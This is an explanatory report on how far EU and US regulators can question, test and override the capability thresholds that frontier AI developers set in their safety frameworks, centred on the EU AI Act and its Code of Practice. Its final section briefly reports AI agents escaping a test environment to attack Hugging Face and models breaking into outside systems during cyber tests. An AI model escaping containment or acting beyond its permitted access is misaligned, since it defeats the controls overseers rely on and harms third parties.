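# Regulators' powers over the capability thresholds that frontier AI developers set for themselves

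## Capability thresholds and the powers a regulator can have over them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents naming the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions they will take once a model has them. Each company picks the abilities, designs the tests, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can later change the document. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to put these choices in writing and keep to them. Public authorities differ considerably in their powers to dispute or replace those choices.

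### Thresholds, safeguards and frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined by the developer, at which it plans to give a model stronger safeguards or hold it back. The safeguards are refusals, monitoring, restricted access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without the other controls). The developer's framework is the document that sets out its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a document, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

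OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, for example, sorts chemical and biological capability into three tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 when it gives novices help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the help against what that person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Tier 3 when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when it can run the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat through connected equipment with no human involved.

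Because the direct experiment would be to have novices make weapons, OpenAI runs stand-in tests instead. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached the next capability tier. Some of these tests can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. The company therefore also considers other evidence, such as whether experts can get harmful help from the model, before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as above a threshold because it could not show that the model was below it.

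So the developer both writes the threshold and decides whether it has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company said it had based this view on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a safety report dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic made both judgments itself, and they are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

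Frameworks differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for several safeguards on models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. These are classifiers (smaller AI models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the controls, and security for the model weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, the promise also covers development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected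 systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI therefore has two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* exists to meet specific legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California. A regulator that can enforce a company's legal document may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

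### Why developers wrote them first

Developers set capability thresholds before legislators did, partly in the hope that legislators would follow. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, based on what it calls an "if-then" principle, under which stricter safeguards apply if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. OpenAI followed that December, by its own account well before its models came near the abilities it was worried about. A legislator drafting at that time would have had little to go on. Even in its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In a statement in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company recalled hoping that such policies would become industry standards or inform laws. To some extent they did.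 California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and a year later signed a lighter one, which leaves the standards and methods to the company but binds it to whatever it has written down (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Anthropic endorsed that lighter bill, saying it would formalize what many developers already did. Developers choose the wording in Europe too. METR offers sample risk tiers for companies that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and notes that the Code does not prescribe them.

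### A hypothetical rewritten threshold

Suppose a developer has one threshold for biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can help novices make known agents. Shortly before a release, tests indicate that the new model can do this. The developer then rewrites the threshold so that a model crosses it only if it can help experts make new agents, which this model cannot do. The model can now be released with ordinary safeguards instead of the stronger ones the old threshold required, although it is still just as useful to novices.

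The two wordings resemble OpenAI's Tier 2 and Tier 3, but OpenAI keeps both tiers. Anthropic also has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons.

Developers routinely revise their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern", and reworded its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. In 2024 it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first envisaged, did not require the stronger safeguards. A developer may also revise its framework with a particular model in mind. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra had neared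 the Critical level. Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra to be at that level, so the rewriting did not keep the model below the threshold.

The hypothetical developer could also have an honest reason for the change, such as new evidence that novices fail at laboratory work whatever a chatbot tells them. Or it may want to meet a launch date. Someone who reads only the new text cannot tell which reason it had.

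### Adherence and adequacy

An adherence review checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while an adequacy review judges whether that framework is good enough. An adherence review of the rewritten threshold finds nothing wrong, because the model is below the threshold and the developer has applied the safeguards the text requires. Only an adequacy review considers whether a developer ought to have a threshold for novices at all, which is the question most people would want answered.

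Developers' own arrangements show the same split. About once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept to its policy, and limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In some circumstances it also has outsiders assess the reasoning in its risk reports, and they may publish their disagreements. That is much closer to an adequacy review, but the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI undertakes to carry out its own assessment of whether its legal framework is adequate at least every twelve months, and to fix any non-adherence it finds under the EU Code.

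There is a decent case for a regulator that only checks whether developers adhere to their own thresholds. The check is fairly predictable, since the developer wrote the commitments and knows what they require. The regulator does not have to judge how much a chatbot helps an amateur biologist, which the company probably understands better. And the developer can revise its methods as the science changes, without waiting for a legislature.

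The weakness of adherence review is that a developer can fix a breach of its policy by editing the policy. In a small and harmless example from 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then clarified the deadline and extended it to six months, explaining that hurried tests are worse tests. That may well be right, but an adherence reviewer has no basis for judging it. Gaps in a policy cause similar trouble. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's account of the 2025 revision, observed that the company had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds, which left a reviewer no responses to check its conduct against. If penalties attach only to broken promises, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi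 concluded that "the central principle is trust" in Anthropic's voluntary policy, since the company can change the contents at any time.

In the same policy, Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

In practice, the two reviews can be hard to separate. OpenAI commits itself to keeping its framework "state-of-the-art" and to reducing risks to acceptable levels. To check adherence to those commitments, a regulator would have to form a view on what the state of the art is or what level of risk is acceptable. How far it could go in doing so depends on its statute and on the courts.

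### What each power would allow

The powers below run roughly from weakest to strongest, but a legislature can give a regulator a strong power without also giving it a weaker one.

The weakest power a regulator can have is the right to receive a developer's framework. The regulator would then see the new threshold and, if the law also requires reasons for changes, the developer's explanation, but it might see them late. Under California's law, as Singer and Phillips-Robins describe it, a company has thirty days to publish a changed framework with a justification, so a developer that rewrote its threshold a week before a launch could publish the change three weeks after the launch.

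A regulator with the power to ask questions can check the developer's explanation. It can demand the test results, drafts and dates, and establish whether the developer already knew, when it decided to move the threshold, that the model would cross the old one. If the regulator can also test the model, it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. Its own evaluators could measure how much the model helps novices, provided they get a version with the refusals switched off (otherwise they measure the safeguards, not the ability). But even if they confirm that the model would have crossed the old threshold, a regulator with only these powers can do little beyond publishing the finding, if the law lets it.

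A power to punish departures from the developer's own text brings the first penalty, but that penalty mostly wouldn't apply here, because the developer has complied with the framework as it now stands. The regulator could still punish carelessness in making the change, such as releasing a model before the new text took effect or skipping a step in the procedure for changes. OpenAI, for example, has committed to putting material updates before a committee of its foundation's board and publishing the changes with reasons. A developer that did all this properly would not be penalized.

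Adequacy review starts with the power to judge a framework's text inadequate. The regulator could find that a framework with no threshold for novices leaves out a serious and foreseeable danger, and the developer would have to defend removing the threshold on the merits. The regulator would need a standard to judge by, either from the statute or from what comparable companies do; it could point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for novices. The finding alone isn't binding, so the regulator also needs an order power, the authority to require a change or a restriction after finding a fault. It could then tell the developer to restore the old threshold, or to apply the stronger safeguards to this model even if the framework doesn't require them. Because the finding must come first, the model may have been on sale for months before the regulator can order anything.

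Setting minimum content by rule deals with the problem earlier, and for every developer at once. If a rule already required each framework to include a threshold no higher than helping novices with known agents, an official could establish that the rewrite was unlawful by comparing it with the rule. But somebody has to write the rule before the evidence is in. A regulator that had copied Anthropic's thresholds into law in 2023 would have locked in the threshold on self-copying models, which the company dropped a year later. Anthropic has also found that listing specific controls for future capability levels is too rigid.

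Approval power means that the developer needs the regulator's consent before acting. It can apply to changes in the framework, in which case the old threshold stays in force until the regulator accepts the new one, or to releases, in which case the developer can't release the model until the regulator consents. Either way, the developer has to persuade the regulator, whereas under an order power the regulator has to build a case against the developer. If the regulator is slow, approval power keeps a possibly harmless model off the market, while an order power leaves a risky one on it.

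The last power, and the most extreme form of an order, is to take the model off the market. If the law lets the regulator act on the danger itself, evidence that the model helps novices make known agents would be enough, whatever threshold the developer had in force. If the law requires a breach of the framework first, the developer can avoid this power too by rewriting the threshold. If the developer has released the weights for download, withdrawal ends the developer's own service but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

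## The European standard that a developer's thresholds must meet

In the European Union, a developer's thresholds must satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act, although the article doesn't mention thresholds. It applies to "providers" (companies that put a model on the EU market) of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add smaller models. According to the Commission's summary of the article, providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and intrusion. Thresholds fall under the duty to assess and mitigate risks, but the article doesn't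 state how much risk may remain after mitigation or who decides.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing steps through ten safety and security commitments for the companies that Article 55 covers. Independent experts wrote it, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, had to organise the process.

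### From a list of risks to a release decision

A company that signs the Code starts by listing the systemic risks of its model. The list must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also look for others, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

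For each of the four risks, the company then defines "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for capability thresholds. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be "appropriate", measurable and based on the model's capabilities. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For a risk outside the four, the company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

The company must include the tiers in its framework and justify how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. If governments or other outsiders can influence whether the company proceeds with a model, the framework must describe how.

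After testing the model, the company applies its tiers with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that fail to draw out the model's full ability, later improvements, and safeguards that users get around. Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

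The company submits all this to the AI Office in a model report. The report must give "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, the size of the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Samwald and colleagues). It also includes every evaluation result that helps to explain the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (more if the AI Office asks), and a comparison of the risk with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out.

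| Document | When the company must finish it | When the AI Office gets it | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | Within five business days of the company's final approval | None |
| Revised framework | Without undue delay after a review shows the need; reviews at least every 12 months after release | Within five business days of final approval | None |
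| Model report | Before release | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Only what national security law requires |
| Revised model report | Before release of a deliberate change to the model; otherwise within a reasonable time, and generally every six months for the most capable models | Within five business days of final approval | Only what national security law requires |

The company can use the 15-day extension only if it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The public sees only summaries of the framework and model report. The company publishes these only where necessary to assess or mitigate the risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information.

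The AI Office doesn't have to approve any of these documents. It receives the framework after the company has adopted it, and may not receive a new model's report until the day of release. The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large training run as one model, even if the versions are marketed under different names. A company must therefore finish its revised report before it releases a new version, but may deliver the report a few days after the release. If the original model was on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission acknowledges that this grace period may cover new versions released now.

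### What the company still chooses

The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Each company decides how many risk tiers to define, where each tier begins, which safeguards apply to it, and how wide a safety margin to leave. It may express its risk estimates as probabilities or simply as labels such as "moderate" or "critical".

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must include biological weapons even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated, and must define each tier clearly enough to tell whether a model has reached it. Independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the developer's own tests, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. If it finds nobody, it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk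 is acceptable.

A lot also depends on the terms "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". The glossary that Samwald and colleagues attach to the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The whole framework must be "state-of-the-art", a phrase OpenAI also uses in its commitment. The glossary places the state of the art beyond "best practice", which it defines as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available. An official who wanted to challenge a tier could therefore begin by comparing it with those in other companies' frameworks. That comparison would be less useful if all the companies loosened their tiers together, although the state of the art also includes research and governance outside the companies.

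### What signing changes

The Code is voluntary. Under Article 56, the European Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Commission has found this Code adequate. For companies that sign, it has promised to focus its enforcement on monitoring whether they follow the Code. The signatories have also set up a taskforce to apply the Code consistently, and the Commission says the AI Office chairs it.

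Signing the Code doesn't give a company immunity. According to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A company could in principle keep every commitment and still fail to mitigate a systemic risk.

A company that doesn't sign the code of practice has the same duties under the Act, but Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that under the Commission's guidelines non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

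Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies had signed the code on the first day. By April 2026 the European Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 28 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that the safety chapter probably doesn't affect in practice, because it applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter and has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta is not on the list, and Christoph calls it the most prominent non-signatory. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing.

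The older wording of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to widen a code's reach by approving it and giving it "general validity" throughout the Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect in July, removed that provision. Article 56 still allows the Commission to write "common rules" for carrying out the same duties if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. These rules could set minimum content for thresholds, such as a compulsory tier for help to novices, but the Commission would first have to reverse its finding that the present Code is adequate.

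### Too high, or only badly justified?

The AI Office might think that one of a signatory's tiers is too high, even if the signatory has defined measurable tiers, explained them at length and applied them faithfully. The text is unclear on whether the Office may act on that opinion.

On a narrow reading, the company defines the tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can check only that the tiers have the right form, that the company has given reasons for them and that it has applied them with a margin. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes roughly this view. It says providers decide what level of risk is acceptable but are constrained by having to fix their criteria in advance. The Commission's promise to concentrate on adherence to the Code also fits this reading.

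The broader reading starts from the word "appropriate". A tier that a dangerous model can stay below is not suitable for mitigating the danger, however clearly the company has worded it. The company must also justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk is acceptable, and it is hard to see how an official could assess that claim without judging where the tier is set. The recitals, which guide interpretation, support this reading. In them, Samwald and colleagues recognise the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking, and call for every measure to be read in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Commission also enforces Article 55, not just the Code.

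The European Commission's published answers to questions about the Act mention "(acceptable) systemic risk" without explaining who decides what is acceptable. The Commission reserves the right to issue guidance that bears on concepts in the Code, and would consider doing so rapidly if there were an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. The signatories have accepted that the chapter is to be read in accordance with AI Office guidance, so the AI Office could publish its view of what makes a biological tier appropriate without amending the Code. A rapid amendment would need the signatories' agreement.

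The broader reading seems better, mainly because of the words "appropriate" and "ensures", but it may give the AI Office less power than it appears to. If no sound argument supports a tier, "too high" and "badly justified" are the same finding, which the AI Office can make on either reading. The readings lead to different results when the company's argument is sound but the AI Office is more cautious. For example, a company might show convincingly that its tier keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in a thousand, when officials would accept only one in ten thousand. The officials could cite stricter competitors and the precautionary principle, but no figure in the Act or the Code. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether that is enough, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026.

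The Commission's position is clearer against a company that hasn't signed the Code, because the Act expressly makes the Commission the judge of whether that company's means of compliance are adequate. Meta, which hasn't signed, may have avoided the Code's procedures but exposed its thresholds to a more open-ended review.

### The rewritten threshold under the Code

The hypothetical developer's old threshold was help for novices with known biological agents, and its new one is help for experts with new agents. The new threshold passes the Code's formal tests because it concerns a capability, it is measurable, and the model hasn't reached it. The old framework would have failed the last test because the model had reached the framework's only biological tier. The developer therefore needed to add a higher tier, but it should not have deleted the lower one at the same time.

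The AI Office could object to the deletion even on the narrow reading. The Code's description of the chemical and biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and helping novices does that. A framework whose only tier concerns experts leaves out that part of a compulsory risk, so the developer would struggle to justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. Officials would have evidence for the objection, because the developer must include the relevant test results in its model report whichever threshold is in force.

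If a developer rewrote its framework a week before a launch, the AI Office would have the unredacted text by about launch day, along with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. California would allow the developer until three weeks after the launch. The developer might also have to delay the launch, because a company must approve its framework at least two weeks before release. But that deadline appears in the measure on creating a framework, and the measure on updating one has no equivalent. If the deadline doesn't cover updates, CSET is too optimistic in thinking that pre-defined criteria stop providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

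A less blatant rewrite would be harder for the AI Office to challenge. The developer could keep a threshold for novices but raise it, from the model giving them substantial help to the model making their success more likely than not, and cite new evidence that novices fail at laboratory work. Every part of the compulsory risk would still have a tier, and the developer would have given a reason for the change. The choice between the two readings would matter here, because the AI Office would have to review the threshold's adequacy in order to object. It would need to examine the laboratory evidence and conclude that the new level is still too dangerous.

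### Standards that could replace the Code

The Code is a stopgap, since the European Commission's *Article 53* allows providers to rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers, so the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the law despite following it. Signatories of the Code get no such presumption.

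The standard may take a while to prepare. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in preparing standards as a reason for adjusting the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the law. In the meantime, the Commission intends to consider formal updates to the Code at least every two years.

Developers are already pushing for industry-led safety standards while governments scrutinise recent AI hacking incidents, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, which names Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies have a fair claim to be involved, since they wrote the first thresholds and run most of the tests. But a standard that only required developers to define and justify their tiers would let them set the levels, as the Code does, and would also give the presumption of conformity to a developer with a high but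 well-documented tier. If the standard fixed the levels instead, a developer that raised its own threshold above them would lose that presumption.

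## The EU AI Office's powers to question, test and order, and their use

An official who thinks a developer's threshold is too high can act only through the enforcement powers in the AI Act. Member states and the European Commission share enforcement of the Act as a whole (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), but the Commission has "exclusive powers" over the chapter on general-purpose models and entrusts the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A national authority that is worried about a model can ask the Commission to use those powers.

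The European Commission's online edition of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, sets out these powers in Article 90 (alerts from scientists), Article 91 (requests for information), Article 92 (evaluations), Article 93 (measures and commitments) and Article 101 (fines). Each fine in the table is capped at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Step | What triggers it | What the company must do | If the company refuses |
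|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission wants documents the Act requires, or needs more information to assess compliance | Answer fully and by the deadline | Fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model | Fine |
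| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | Carry out the measures | Fine |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" | Limit the model's availability or take it off the market | Fine |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The company offers them in talks with the AI Office and the Commission accepts | Keep them | The Commission can reopen proceedings it had closed |

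### Alerts and questions

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the scientific panel, whose duties include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, but it must describe the facts and give its reasons. After an alert, the AI Office informs the AI Board and may use any of its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. An alert must concern a model, so the panel could warn that a model helps novices make biological weapons, but it could not issue an alert only because a developer had set a threshold badly.

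The AI Office can also learn of problems from other companies and from insiders. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that firms building products on another company's model may complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The general public's complaints tool doesn't cover those articles, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says that engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. An employee who knew why a company had moved a threshold would be a valuable source.

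The Commission can ask questions without first receiving an alert or a complaint. Under Article 91, it may request any documents a company has drawn up to comply with Article 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of the fines.

If the Commission asked the hypothetical developer for its drafts of the rewritten biological threshold, the developer might object that the drafts aren't necessary for assessing compliance. Objecting would be risky, because the Commission can fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer as well as for not answering.

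### Access for the Commission's own tests

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only if it has found the company's answers insufficient, but it can do so to investigate a systemic risk without first asking the company for anything. Article 92 allows such investigations "in particular" after an alert from the panel, so an alert isn't required.

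The Act mentions access through APIs (the interfaces by which other software uses a model) and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, is far more detailed. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state during use. It may also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn what the evaluators tried.

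The regulation also forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". It doesn't mention refusals, but they would surely count as such a constraint in a test of how much a model can help a novice. If the developer's staff can use a version without refusals, the Commission can ask for it too. On paper, then, the Commission's evaluators can measure the model's underlying ability.

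The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, either directly from the scientific panel or after an open call. It must take into account any contract an expert has had with an AI provider over at least the previous twelve months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. Christoph describes the supply of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thin, so a flat ban might have left the Commission with very few candidates. The company can challenge an expert's independence or qualifications, and the Commission can end an appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

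### What Article 93 leaves out

Article 93 doesn't let the Commission directly order compliance with Article 55. Its first point allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representatives that foreign companies appoint in the EU. It omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk and is therefore the legal basis for everything the EU requires of thresholds. Christoph writes that the Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations, which is a wider power than the text grants. A court would find it hard to read Article 55 into the first point, since the drafters did name that article in the power to request documents.

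For systemic risks, the Commission can instead require mitigation measures, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. This power would work reasonably well against the rewritten threshold. If the AI Office tests the new model and finds that it gives novices substantial help with known biological agents, the Commission can, without ruling that the threshold is inadequate, require stronger safeguards on that model even though the developer's framework no longer calls for them.

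The power is less useful if the developer rewrites the threshold earlier, when none of its models can yet help novices. An evaluation would find nothing alarming, so the Commission could not request mitigation. It would have to wait to evaluate a more capable model or put pressure on the developer another way. Even after an alarming evaluation, the developer could argue that "mitigation measures" covers safeguards on a model, not the wording of a framework. The Commission could fairly reply that the framework determines which safeguards later versions of the same model receive.

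Read literally, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand an extra filter, but not before it can demand that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A court would probably expect solid evidence for a recall anyway, because the measure must be "necessary and appropriate" and a recall is the most drastic one. Still, a company negotiating with the AI Office knows that the Commission could attempt a recall without an evaluation. The article calls all these measures "requests", but they are orders in practice because the Commission can fine a company for ignoring one.

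Negotiation may be the most realistic way to change a threshold. Before requesting measures, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A developer could, for example, offer to restore its threshold for novices. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies settle investigations by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law. But the developer has to make the offer, and the Commission's bargaining position depends on what it could do if the talks failed.

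### Fines, hearings and urgent orders

The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently infringes "the relevant provisions" of the Act, which on a natural reading include Article 55. It could therefore punish a developer for an inadequate threshold even though it can't directly order the developer to correct it. The Commission would have to explain the infringement in its decision, and a developer that left the threshold unchanged would risk another fine, so the effect might be much the same as an order. But the Commission would first have to establish that Article 55 allows it to judge where a developer sets a threshold. It would also have to show intent or negligence, which would be difficult if the developer had followed the Code of Practice and justified its threshold at length. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount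 of a fine.

Article 101 sets the same cap, 3% of turnover, for infringement and for failing to answer properly, carry out a requested measure or give access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or denying access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the article contains no such tier. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for withholding test results is therefore €600 million, not €200 million. Because the cap is the same, a developer can't lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence of a more serious breach. The article also mentions "periodic penalty payments" when explaining how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines.

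The AI Act gives model providers the same procedural rights that businesses have under the EU's regulation on market surveillance of products (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the documents behind the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the Commission's evidence unredacted, on condition that they keep it confidential. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

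The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A slow investigation therefore doesn't easily let a company escape a fine, but ten years is a long time for a model that the company may replace within months.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before proceedings begin, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and prima facie evidence of an infringement, but the Commission doesn't need to complete an evaluation. This power is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, although the Commission must take the initiative.

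The AI Office would still have little time to act, because it may not receive a new model's report until the day of release. It would need to learn of the danger beforehand from a dialogue, a whistleblower or the company's revised framework. A company that received such an order might also challenge its legal basis. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and the company could argue that this does not cover a power to keep products off the market.

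### Dialogues and goodwill before August 2026

The companies' duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office will continue and, if anything, intensify them. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

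Officials could well have questioned thresholds in these talks, since a threshold is part of how a developer assesses risk. If a developer raised or lowered one as a result, the public couldn't easily tell, because the developer could present the change as its own decision. Private talks let an official suggest that a threshold looks too high without having to prove a breach of Article 55, and let a developer concede the point without admitting a breach. But outsiders can't judge whether the AI Office pressed hard, and other developers can't learn from the case.

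Until August 2026 the Commission also needed companies' consent to test their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, the model that set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, but a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was too early to speculate about access and wouldn't say whether the Commission had asked for it. Under Article 92 the Commission could now demand access to such a model once it has met the conditions for an evaluation.

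### The first formal requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, during a series of security failures at the companies it supervises. In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet.

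The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. There were two sets, which is the main reason press reports disagree about who received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes the sets most clearly. One, on safety and security, went to providers that the Commission has not named, including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

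Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives the same figure, more than 30, for the recipients of both sets together. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, answered questions about safety and security, but it has probably merged the two sets. In Mondaq's account, which fits the subjects better, the 30-odd companies were questioned about missing paperwork, and the questions about controlling dangerous models were in the other set.

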